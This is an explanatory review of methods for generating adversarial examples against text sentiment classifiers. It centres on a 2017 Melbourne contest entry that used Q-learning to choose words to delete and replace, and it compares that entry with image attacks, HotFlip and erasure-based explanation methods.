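# Adversarial examples for text by reinforcement learning on flipped labels

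## Background: fooling a text classifier on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had demonstrated such inputs against simple spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks. The best-known examples are images. An attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

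Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. An attacker has to replace whole words, which readers can see and which often changes the sentence's meaning. In *BIBI System Description*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017) of the University of Melbourne worked on this problem using sentences from film reviews. They trained a reinforcement learner to choose which words to change, replaced those words in a second step, and then checked the grammar and labels by hand.

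### Labels, probabilities and loss

A sentiment classifier for film reviews labels a sentence "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its opinion of the film is favorable. The true label is the one a careful human reader would give. For the invented sentence "A slow film with a superb cast", the true label is "positive". Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" a probability of 0.1, numbers that are also invented. The classifier predicts the label with the higher probability, so here it is right.

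The loss measures how badly a classifier does with respect to some stated label. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label:

loss = −ln p(label | sentence)

The loss on the example's true label is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The loss on the wrong class, called the flipped label, is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until the loss on the true labels is small across many sentences. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and edits the sentence to lower the loss on the flipped label. With two classes, the prediction changes when the flipped label's probability passes 0.5, where its loss is about 0.69. The attacker therefore has to reduce the flipped-label loss from 2.30 to below 0.69 without changing the sentence so much that a human reader would also call it negative.

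This is possible partly because of how the classifiers of the time worked. The Melbourne team used a convolutional neural network, which turns each token (a unit of text, usually a word) into a list of numbers, runs a set of filters over every stretch of three, four or five tokens, keeps only the strongest response of each filter, and computes the two probabilities from those. Such a network detects short phrases well but is much weaker at capturing how they fit together. It also learns accidental patterns in its training data. Li and colleagues give the example of "the performance is", a neutral phrase that their network could treat as strong evidence of a positive review because it appeared more often in positive training sentences than in negative ones.

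### What the attacker can get at

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which edit to the input would change the loss fastest. HotFlip, which *destroR* (2025) cites as a white-box attack on text, uses this kind of calculation to choose which characters or words to flip. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the outputs, and each submission is called a query. The type of output matters because some systems return probabilities, which let the attacker tell whether an edit helped a little, while others return only the label, so most edits appear to do nothing until one works.

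The target model is the classifier that the attacker wants to fool. Often the attacker cannot query it freely, or at all. The attacker then usually trains a classifier of their own, called a surrogate model, develops the attack on it, and hopes that the same altered texts also fool the target. This "transfer" happens more often than one might expect. NIST points to research in which separately trained models learned overlapping boundaries between classes, which would explain it. Attacks should also transfer between sentiment classifiers trained on the same few thousand reviews, because both have probably learned many of the same accidental associations.

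Li and colleagues built a surrogate, which they called an "imaginary enemy". They could have inspected its internals but used only its prediction and loss, reasoning that an attacker of most real systems gets no more than that. This assumption is slightly generous to the attacker, because computing the loss requires the output probabilities, and a system that returns only labels would not provide them.

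People make adversarial examples for defence as well as attack. In adversarial training, developers add the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, so that the model learns to handle them. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, but notes that generating the examples during training takes a lot of computation and that the resulting model usually does somewhat worse on ordinary inputs. With text, an edit can also change which label is correct. If it turns a positive sentence into a negative one that is still labelled "positive", the model learns a mistake.

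### Reinforcement learning in brief

Ordinary classifier training needs a right answer for every example, but nobody has a list of the right words to delete from a film review to fool a network. An attacker can still measure how well a deletion worked by running the classifier again and looking at the loss. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this sort of problem, where a learner tries things and gets a score.

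In reinforcement learning, a learner (the "agent") is in some state at each step, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. It aims to make its total reward as large as possible. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy, and a run from a starting state to a stopping point is an episode. In the example, the state is the current sentence plus the token under consideration, and the possible actions are "remove" and "keep". The agent keeps each token until it reaches "superb", which it removes, leaving "A slow film with a cast". If the classifier's probability for "positive" has now dropped from, say, 0.9 to 0.4, the episode ends with a high reward. The agent then starts on another sentence, and over many episodes the policy should come to favour removals that lead to high rewards.

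One complication is that the reward may come many steps after the action that earned it. The standard treatment is to add up all future rewards, but to shrink the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the effect of γ with an example. When γ is 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent is mildly encouraged to be quick. Small values of γ discount later rewards much more heavily. At 0.5, the same reward 15 steps away is worth about 0.00003, and at 0 the agent considers only the next reward.

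There are two main ways to learn a policy. Q-learning does it indirectly, by estimating a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s: the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Given good estimates, the policy is trivial, since the agent just takes the action with the highest value. To improve the estimates, the learner compares what it expected with what it got. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, it updates

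Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state and η is a small step size. If removing "superb" turned out better than the estimate, the estimate goes up. An agent that always took the action with the highest current value would never find out about the others, so the usual recipe makes it act at random a small fraction ε of the time. And because there are far too many possible sentences for a table of values, a neural network computes the estimates instead, which is what "deep" Q-learning refers to.

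Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning values. The policy is a set of probabilities (for instance, remove "superb" with probability 0.5), and the learner changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, so that actions from successful episodes become more likely. According to Murphy, Q-learning can fail to converge when a network replaces the table, whereas policy-gradient methods provably reach at least a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. However, their estimates of which direction raises the reward are very noisy, and learning can be slow. Li and colleagues chose Q-learning.

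### The contest: Build It Break It, The Language Edition

The Melbourne system was an entry in a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same problem with the same data. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017), the organisers, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, trace the idea to a 2016 panel discussion where some of the panellists, all specialists in language processing, acknowledged that they could probably break any system in their field with very little effort. The organisers thought this was because researchers test their systems on data that looks like the training data, so anything rare there, such as certain uses of negation, hardly affects the score. They borrowed the format from a cybersecurity contest at the University of Maryland in which some teams write software and others attack it.

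The contest had three rounds. First, "builders" made sentiment classifiers. The organisers supplied 6,921 training sentences from film reviews on the site Rotten Tomatoes, each with a crowd-sourced sentiment score between 0 and 1. They labelled sentences scoring below 0.4 "negative" and those above 0.6 "positive", and discarded the ones in between. Then "breakers" tried to write sentences that the classifiers would get wrong. In the last round, the builders ran their systems on the breakers' sentences. The breakers had six classifiers to fool: two from Melbourne, a deliberately simple baseline by the researcher Kyunghyun Cho, and three that the organisers added.

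Breakers had to submit minimal pairs, each consisting of a sentence from a fixed pool and a version of it with one small, identifiable change. (Ettinger and colleagues put the pool at 500 sentences, while two of the teams counted 521.) A pair "breaks" a system if the system gets exactly one of the two sentences right. This rule helps diagnose errors, because if a system fails on only one sentence, the change is a good candidate for the cause, but if it fails on both, the change explains nothing.

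The breaker could keep or change the true label, and stated the labels of both sentences. The contest's web page, UMIACS's *Build It, Break It*, gives an example of each kind of pair. Changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" keeps the label positive, but may fool a classifier that treats "mad" as a negative word. Changing "Every actor in this movie is horrible" to "Every actor in this movie is wonderful" switches the label from negative to positive, though the organisers warned that even a stupid system would probably handle this pair. A system fails on the first kind of pair if it changes its prediction, and on the second if it doesn't.

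The organisers did not give breakers the classifiers. They had considered collecting the builders' code, but instead had each team run its own system and send in the predictions. Breakers received only a file of predictions for 500 other sentences, scheduled for one week before the pairs were due. A breaker who wanted to test thousands of edits by machine therefore needed a surrogate classifier. The Melbourne team was also a builder and used its own sentence-trained network, so its surrogate was one of the six targets.

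Two of the four teams that entered as sentiment breakers wrote their pairs by hand. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017) of Utrecht University, in *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, relied on words that convey a judgement without being positive or negative themselves, such as "hardly", "too" and "supposedly". They inserted "hardly" into a sentence that called the film *Munich* more measured and classy than Spielberg's action-adventures, and only about half of the systems detected that the sentence was no longer praise. They also used references to well-known names, changes of syntax, and punctuation. Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017) of Ohio State University, in *Breaking NLP*, sorted 99 pairs under four headings: grammar and word form, meaning, implied meaning, and knowledge of the world. One of their edits only put quotation marks around "terrific" in a sentence about an actor.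 All but 12 of their pairs changed the true label.

The other two teams generated their sentences by machine. VTeX, a company in Vilnius, trained a network to reproduce film-review sentences and then retrained copies of it on only the positive or only the negative ones. The team hoped the "negative" copy would reproduce neutral or positive sentences with a negative slant. Half of the output contained gaps where the network had produced no word, and much of the rest was identical to the input. That left about 150 changed sentences, from which the team picked 100 by hand. The method did not include testing whether the sentences fooled a classifier.

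The Melbourne method queries the surrogate at nearly every step. Li and colleagues started with a single objective, which was to find sentences with a low loss on the flipped label and as few changes as possible. Searching for such sentences directly produced nonsense, so they split the job in two. First, a Q-learning agent decides whether to remove or keep each token in a sentence, and its reward depends on how far the surrogate's loss moves and how many tokens it removes. In the running example, it might remove "superb". A substitution step then looks for a replacement, mostly among dictionary synonyms, and queries the surrogate again to see whether the new word helps. The team then discarded pairs that had barely affected the surrogate, removed garbled sentences and those with a wrong or doubtful label, and corrected small grammatical errors such as a missing "the". Of the 521 original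 sentences, 42 yielded a pair that they were willing to submit.

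## Stating the objective: push the model towards the flipped label

Li and colleagues adapted their objective from attacks on images, where a small change is easy to define and to make.

### The image attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the observation that an imperceptibly small change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. An attacker can therefore pick a wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it. Let x be the image (a list of pixel values between 0 and 1), r the change, f the classifier and l the chosen wrong label. The problem is then:

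minimise ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues moved the condition on the label into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The constant c sets the price of changing the image. If c is very high, the cheapest option is to leave the image alone. If c is close to zero, the attacker can wreck the image at no cost. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure as solving this problem repeatedly for different values of c until one of them gives the closest image that still fools the classifier. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the smallest c that works. But since c multiplies the size of the change,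 the closest image should come from the largest.)

The method found a nearly identical adversarial image for every sample on every network tested. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On one network for handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. With random noise about sixteen times stronger, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right, though people could hardly read them.

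Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster way to get a good direction. Their "fast gradient sign method" uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel's value went up a little. The change is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss, θ the classifier's parameters, y the true label and ∇ₓ J the gradient. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This takes a single gradient calculation. With ε at 0.25 on handwritten digits, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A stronger one got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

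Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such a crude method to the number of pixels. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n. For an image with 150,000 input values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 (the first two numbers are invented), the shift is 10.5, although no single value has visibly changed. "A slow film with a superb cast" has only seven words, so an attacker has no comparable number of small changes to add up.

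The two attacks also differ in which label they use. Szegedy and colleagues lower the loss on a chosen wrong label, while the fast gradient sign method raises the loss on the true one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the one-step version of each:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, true label))

x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, target label))

### Melbourne's version

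Li and colleagues follow Szegedy's form and aim at the wrong label:

minimise over θₕ: Lₛ(h(x), 1 − l) + α · distance(h(x), x)

In this equation, x is the original sentence and l is its true label (Szegedy's l was the wrong label). Labels are 0 for negative and 1 for positive, so 1 − l is the flipped label. The perturbing function h has adjustable parameters θₕ and turns x into an altered sentence, h(x). s is the system under attack, in practice the surrogate, and Lₛ is its loss. The distance term measures how much the sentence has changed, and α is the penalty per unit of distance, which the team set to 2 by experiment.

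Unlike the image version, this objective is minimized over θₕ. Szegedy and colleagues solved a new problem for each image, whereas the Melbourne team wanted to train one function that would work on any sentence. The Melbourne team also kept α fixed, while c in the image version varied from image to image.

A more serious difference is that a short distance guarantees much less in text. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" changes only one word and should give a very low loss on the flipped label, because the sentence is now negative. The edit would do very well on the equation, but it isn't an adversarial example. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) calls an attack invalid if it changes the true label. The contest did let breakers change the label, but a system fails on such a pair when its prediction stays the same, and minimising this equation makes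 the prediction change. The equation also has no term for grammar. Images don't need an equivalent, because any pixel values between 0 and 1 form an image, but most sequences of words are not sentences.

### Which label did the learner use?

Suppose that replacing "superb" with "formidable" lowers the surrogate's probability for "positive" from 0.9 to 0.3. The loss on the true label rises by 1.099, from −ln 0.9 = 0.105 to −ln 0.3 = 1.204. The loss on the flipped label falls by 1.946, from −ln 0.1 = 2.303 to −ln 0.7 = 0.357.

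Both differences matter because the two published accounts of the learner don't quite match. Ettinger and colleagues say it was "optimizing on reversed labels", as in the equation. Li and colleagues describe its reward as the difference in loss between the original sentence and what remains after the removals, but don't specify the label. The simplest reading that fits both accounts is that the reward was the drop in loss on the flipped label.

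With only two classes, the choice makes no difference to which edit of a given length comes out best. If p is the probability of the true label, the two losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p). Whenever p falls, the first rises and the second falls, so both put any set of edits to the same sentence in the same order. But they put different values on those edits, as these figures for a sentence that starts at 0.9 show:

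| Probability of "positive" after the edit | Rise in true-label loss | Fall in flipped-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 1.609 |
| 0.3 | 1.099 | 1.946 |
| 0.2 | 1.504 | 2.079 |
| 0.1 | 2.197 | 2.197 |
| 0.01 | 4.500 | 2.293 |

The loss values matter once each change carries a penalty. Suppose that the distance is the number of changed tokens and α is 2, so each changed token adds a penalty of 2. The "formidable" edit then isn't worth making under either loss, even though it changes the prediction. (In the equation, the original sentence scores 2.303 and the edited one 0.357 + 2 = 2.357, and lower is better.) A one-word edit that reduced the true label's probability to 0.2 would be worth making under the flipped-label loss but not under the true-label loss. The advantage reverses for longer edits. The flipped-label loss can fall by at most 2.303, to zero, so a two-word edit to this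 sentence can never make up for its penalty of 4. The true-label loss has no upper limit, and a two-word edit that reduced the true label's probability to 0.01 would raise that loss by 4.5, which is more than the penalty.

The flipped label is also more informative when the classifier starts out very confident. If an edit moves the probability of "positive" from 0.9999 to 0.99, the true-label loss rises by only about 0.01, while the flipped-label loss falls by 4.6. A learner given only the true-label loss would get almost no signal from this progress. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes a related problem with images, where one attack failed when the loss was zero because the gradient gave no useful direction. The paper recommends using the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities.

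With three or more classes, the two objectives can lead to different edits. Suppose a classifier also has a "neutral" label, and one edit results in probabilities of 0.3 for "positive", 0.65 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "negative", while another results in 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. An attacker who wants to raise the loss on "positive" will choose the first edit, because it gives a loss of 1.204 rather than 0.916. An attacker who wants the classifier to predict "negative" will choose the second, because it gives a loss on "negative" of 0.693 rather than 2.996.

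*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes how raising the loss on the true label can produce trivial errors on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. To get more interesting mistakes, it targets the class that the network considers least likely, so that a dog might be classified as an airplane. With so many wrong classes, an attacker has to choose which to target. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) attacks each wrong class in turn, while *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) first ranks the classes by how far each one is behind the predicted class and how quickly a change to the image would close the gap. The sentiment contest had only one wrong class to target.

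### Why a gradient step doesn't work on words

An attacker with full access to the network can calculate a gradient for a word's embedding (the numbers that represent the word inside the network), just as for pixels. The gradient might show, for example, that the loss would rise if the first number for "superb" went up by 0.01 and the second went down by 0.01. But almost certainly no word has exactly those numbers, and a sentence can only contain actual words. Images don't have this problem because any brightness value gives a valid pixel.

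Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to get around this by using the nearest available word. For each word, they calculated the direction that would most reduce the probability of the current prediction, then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding lay closest to that direction. They repeated this one word at a time until the prediction changed. Changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71, made their classifier wrong on all 2,000 training reviews. But the resulting sentences were often poor. For example, the attack turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader can still guess that the reviewer disliked the film, but no reviewer would write this. Papernot and colleagues left grammar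 to future work.

Without a usable gradient, the attacker has to choose from a finite list at every position. Li and colleagues point out that this is an integer programming problem, where the unknowns are whole numbers (here, the index of the dictionary entry at each position). Such problems are NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case without the running time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger. With a 10,000-word dictionary, there are 10²⁸ possible seven-word sequences.

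This is probably not why the direct approach failed. The contest called for small changes, and there are only about 70,000 ways to change one word of a seven-word sentence. An attacker with their own surrogate can try them all. There are about 2 billion two-word changes, but a good approximate search doesn't have to try every one.

The team did try such a search, called simulated annealing. It starts from a sentence and proposes a random change at each step. It always accepts a change that improves the objective, and sometimes accepts one that worsens it, to avoid getting stuck at the first sentence that no single change can improve. A setting called the temperature, which falls as the search continues, controls how often it accepts worse changes. In the usual version, the search accepts a change that worsens the objective by 0.5 with probability e^(−0.5/T), which is 61% at a temperature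 T of 1 and under 1% at 0.1.

Li and colleagues report very little about the trial beyond its nonsensical output. They name the method in a footnote and say they are not presenting the results, so there are no example sentences, settings or success rates.

They offer two explanations. One is that words have no natural order. A brightness of 120 looks much like 119 or 121, but neighbouring entries in a dictionary can have unrelated meanings, so a search can't approach a good word gradually. The other is that the space of meanings is "non-convex", which roughly means that the route from one good sentence to another can pass through bad ones. Both would make the search harder, but even a perfect search could have returned nonsense, because the equation doesn't penalise it. "A slow film with a the cast" would score just as well as a fluent sentence with the same loss and distance.

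Later work supports the idea that the objective was at least part of the problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used Metropolis-Hastings sampling, another random search that accepts or rejects proposed changes. Their search favours sentences with a high value of

LM(x) · C(ỹ | x)

where LM(x) is the probability that a language model gives to the sentence and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label ỹ. The negative logarithm of this product is the loss on the wrong label plus a penalty for unlikely sentences. So it is close to Melbourne's equation, with fluency in place of distance. On 1,000 film reviews, the version that used only the classifier's outputs succeeded 98.7% of the time, with about 1,370 queries per review on average.

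This experiment differs from the Melbourne trial because the reviews were longer and Zhang and colleagues barred changes to sentiment words and negations. Fluent rewrites could still change the meaning. In a second task, the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence described a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the search changed the second from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The classifier switched from "follows" to "neutral", which looks like the correct answer for the new sentence.

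Other random searches consider the size of the change after finding texts that fool the classifier, so they don't need a weight like α. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) collects many candidates and keeps the one with the smallest change among those that fool the classifier. In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) use one search to find adversarial examples and a second to make the changes less noticeable.

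### HotFlip: using the gradient to rank swaps

Three months after the contest workshop, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, published another way to use gradients on text. They use the gradient only to estimate what each possible swap would do. To do this, they represent a word as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else. Swapping word a for word b at position i then means changing one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss on the true label, which *OutFlip* (2021) writes out for whole words, comes to

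∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

The first term is the slope of the loss for the new word's entry, and the second is the slope for the old word's entry. The attacker runs the classifier once forwards to get the loss and once backwards to get all the slopes, then picks the swap with the largest estimated increase. For the seven-word sentence, these two passes replace about 70,000 queries. The estimates are less accurate than queries because a slope describes the effect of tiny changes, and a swap is a large change. For edits with several swaps, HotFlip keeps a few of the best partial edits, recalculates the slopes for each and continues from there.

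The method works very well when it changes single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a news classifier from 57% confidence that a story belonged under "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled this classifier on more than 90% of the texts they tried, even when they required it to be at least 90% confident in the wrong answer.

Replacing whole words was much harder. They attacked a convolutional network of the same design as Melbourne's, on the collection of film-review sentences that also supplied the contest's training data. Since an unrestricted attack could replace "good" with "bad", they required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not replace very common words such as "the". With one or two swaps they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the sentences that the network had classified correctly. Melbourne's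 42 pairs from 521 sentences come to 8%, but people had corrected and selected those pairs, and not all of them fooled the systems in the contest.

HotFlip had full access to its target and an efficient way to rank swaps, but it still found very few adversarial examples. This suggests that the main difficulty in swapping whole words is that few replacements keep the meaning, and that a better search can't do much about it.

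### Splitting the problem in two

After the annealing trial, Li and colleagues picked the tokens first and replaced them in a separate step, which makes the search far smaller. If the learner can only keep or remove each token, a seven-word sentence has 128 possible outcomes instead of 10²⁸. The learner also doesn't need to learn synonyms or grammar, and the second step has to find replacements for only a few positions.

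Two-step attacks later became standard for whole words, though the steps were usually different. According to *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), attackers generally first limit the possible replacements to ones that should keep the sentence valid and natural, then search for the best combination, choosing the positions and the new words together. The Melbourne learner chose positions before it had seen any replacements and judged each token by the effect of removing it, which can miss good edits. For instance, removing "cast" from the example might leave the classifier's probability at 0.9, so the learner would keep the word, even if changing it to "ensemble" would have fooled the classifier.

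## Picking the words to change with Q-learning

Li and colleagues reasoned that most text classifiers relied on short runs of words, so an attacker should find the few tokens that matter most and change only those. Their own surrogate also relies on short runs, with filters that cover every run of three, four or five tokens. "A slow film with a superb cast" has 12 such runs, and six of them include "superb". Deleting the word removes those six and creates three new ones, including "with a cast".

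The learner, which gets only the surrogate's output, has to find such tokens by trial and error.

### One sentence, one game

Each game uses one randomly chosen sentence. The learner starts at the first token. Its policy, π(x|c), takes a token x and the sentence c that contains it, and returns either "remove" or "keep". If the learner removes the token, the shortened sentence becomes the context for its next decision, so its choice about "cast" can depend on whether "superb" is still in the sentence.

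The reward comes only when the game ends. To compute it, the program runs the surrogate on the original sentence and on the tokens that remain, takes the difference between the two losses, and subtracts a penalty for the number of tokens removed. Then it picks another sentence.

Suppose that the learner removes only "superb", and that this lowers the surrogate's probability for "positive" from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on the true label rises from 0.105 to 2.303, a difference of 2.197. (The loss on the flipped label falls by the same amount, so in this case it doesn't matter which label the team used.) If the penalty is 2 for each removed token, the result is

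reward = 2.197 − 2 × 1 = 0.197

Removing "superb" is only slightly better than keeping the whole sentence, which would give a reward of 0. Removing "slow" as well would add another penalty of 2 and would probably make the surrogate's prediction more positive, since "slow" is a criticism.

The substitution step later puts a new word in the gap, so it doesn't matter that "A slow film with a cast" reads oddly.

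### The Q-network and its settings

The team used the algorithm from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network on seven video games. The network takes a state and computes one value for each possible action. In the Melbourne version, these values are Q(s, remove) and Q(s, keep).

After each decision, the program stores a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the new state s′. To train the network, it draws a random batch of these records and calculates a target y for each:

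y = r, if the action ended the game

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), otherwise

It then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce (y − Q(s, a))². This is the Q-learning update from the background section, adapted for a neural network, and γ is again the discount factor.

Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for training on stored records rather than on each decision as it happens. The program can use each record more than once. A network learns inefficiently from consecutive records because they are very similar (here, they contain nearly the same sentence). The current policy also determines which records come next, so training only on the latest ones can cause a feedback loop in which the policy gets stuck or the estimates diverge.

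The Melbourne network gets its input from word2vec, a method that gives words with similar uses similar lists of numbers, and passes those numbers through a small network that extracts features from them. Some of its training settings are quite different from the ones for the video games:

| Setting | Melbourne | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 2 | 4 to 18 |
| Records per batch | 128 | 32 |
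| Records in memory | up to 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of random actions (ε) | starts at 0.3 | falls from 1 to 0.1 |

The team also limited each game to 100 rounds and set the discount factor γ to 0.01 and the penalty α to 2. They don't report how many games the learner played, how ε changed after the start, or how often the learner found a removal that changed the surrogate's prediction.

### Rounds, penalty and discount

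Some of these settings are hard to interpret. If a "round" is one decision about one token, which is the simplest reading, a game on the seven-word example could end after seven rounds, and few sentences would reach the limit of 100. But Li and colleagues write that the game repeats until it reaches the limit, which suggests that the learner goes back to the start of the sentence and continues. It would then pass each of the seven tokens about 14 times. With 30% random actions, half of them removals, each token would have about a 90% chance of being randomly removed by the end of the game, so hardly anything would be left of the sentence early in training.

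The scale of the penalty is also unclear. The team penalised "the number of removed tokens" and set α to 2, which most naturally means 2 per token. This is extremely strict under the flipped-label loss. Because that loss can't fall below zero, removing one token can earn a positive reward only if the surrogate initially gives the true label a probability above 86.5%. The threshold rises to 98.2% for two tokens and 99.75% for three. If the probability starts at 90%, removing one token must lower it below 26% to earn a positive reward.

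If the team divided the number of removed tokens by the length of the sentence, the penalty would be much smaller. For removing "superb", it would be 2 × 1/7, or 0.286, and the reward would be 1.911. Removing two or three words would often be worthwhile too. The paper doesn't give an example of a reward, so readers can't check which version the team used.

The most puzzling setting is the discount factor of 0.01, which divides a decision's value by 100 for each step between the decision and the reward. "Superb" is the sixth of seven tokens, so if the game ends after the seventh, removing it has a value of 0.01 × 0.197, or about 0.002, and keeping it has a value of 0. For "slow", five steps before the end, the discount divides the final reward by 10 billion. If the game lasts 100 rounds, it divides the reward by 10¹⁹⁸ for the first decision, and the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks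 would round the result to zero.

With exact values, the learner could still make the right choices, because the policy picks the action with the highest value, and discounting shrinks all values by the same factor if every game on a sentence has the same length. But a network's estimates are never exact, and an error of a few thousandths is enough to reverse the order. With γ at 0.99, removing "superb" would have had a value of 0.195, which is much easier to tell apart from 0.

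The paper says that the reward comes at the end of the game. The low discount would make sense if the program copied that reward into every record from the game, which the paper doesn't mention, or if it instead rewarded each removal for its immediate effect. Either way, the learner would have had a clear signal for every decision and hardly any need to look ahead.

If there was only one reward per game, learning would also have been slow because few records contained a reward. In games of 100 rounds, a batch of 128 records would include only one or two with a reward, on average.

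### Erasing words to explain a classifier

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky of Stanford had already trained a learner to delete words from reviews, in order to explain a classifier's decisions rather than attack it. They noted that their method was closely related to adversarial examples, but the Melbourne team doesn't cite their paper.

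They started with single words. To measure a word's importance, they deleted it and calculated the relative change in the loss on the correct label:

importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

(The formula in their paper subtracts in the opposite order, but only this version fits the signs of their results.) In the running example, "superb" would score 2.197 / 0.105, or about 20.9. They averaged these scores over sentences from the collection of film reviews that supplied the contest's training data. For their most accurate network, "masterpiece" came first with 104, and "dreadful" came third with 44.

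Deleting a word can produce a score this high without changing the prediction. If a deletion lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.999 to 0.9, the importance is 104, because the change in loss is divided by the original loss, which is very small. The division doesn't affect how words rank within a sentence, though, and an attacker needs only that ranking.

Some words had negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", where it is part of a recommendation. An attacker should not change these words, since they already push the classifier towards the wrong label.

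To study longer phrases, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the classifier's prediction. Trying every set takes far too long for a whole review, so they trained a policy to go through the text and decide for each word whether to remove it. The reward is

1/|D| if the prediction changes, and 0 if it doesn't

where |D| is the number of removed words. Removing just "superb" would earn 1 if it changed the prediction, and removing "superb" and "cast" would earn 0.5. Unlike Melbourne's reward, this can't turn a successful deletion into a loss, because even a very long deletion earns something. But it ignores partial progress. A removal that lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.55 would earn nothing, whereas in Melbourne's version the flipped-label loss would fall by 1.504 before the penalty.

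They also subtracted a smoothness term, which charges a fixed amount each time the policy switches between keeping and removing within a sentence:

γ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the policy removes word t and 0 if it keeps it, and γ is the penalty for each switch, not a discount factor. Removing two neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence causes two switches, while removing two words with a gap between them causes four. With a penalty of 0.05 per switch (an invented number), successfully removing two words would earn a reward of 0.4 if they were neighbours and 0.3 if they weren't. The term therefore encourages the policy to remove whole phrases.

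A policy-gradient method trains the policy. For each review, the program samples a full set of decisions, calculates one reward for the set, and compares it with a second network's estimate of the reward for that review, called the baseline. Training makes every decision in the set more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Every decision gets the same undiscounted reward, so the method avoids Melbourne's problem with early tokens. However, it needs more access to the classifier, because the policy's input is the classifier's internal representation of each word, which someone attacking a black-box system wouldn't have.

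For this experiment they collected about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, averaging 120 words, in which guests had separately scored aspects such as the rooms and the service from 1 to 5. The scores for different aspects tend to be correlated, so to make the classifiers tell them apart, the team selected for each aspect the 50,000 reviews where its score differed most from the others. They trained two kinds of classifier, a bidirectional LSTM (a network that processes the text in both directions) and a memory network, which learns to give some words and sentences more weight than others.

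Li, Monroe and Jurafsky report the results as four sample reviews with the erased words marked. The policy mostly erased opinions about the aspect in question. For the LSTM, it had to erase more words than for the memory network, and it sometimes erased remarks about other aspects. The researchers take this as a sign that the memory network is the better classifier. It was more accurate, but neither model was good. When choosing among five possible scores for rooms, the memory network was right 39.4% of the time and the LSTM 29.8%.

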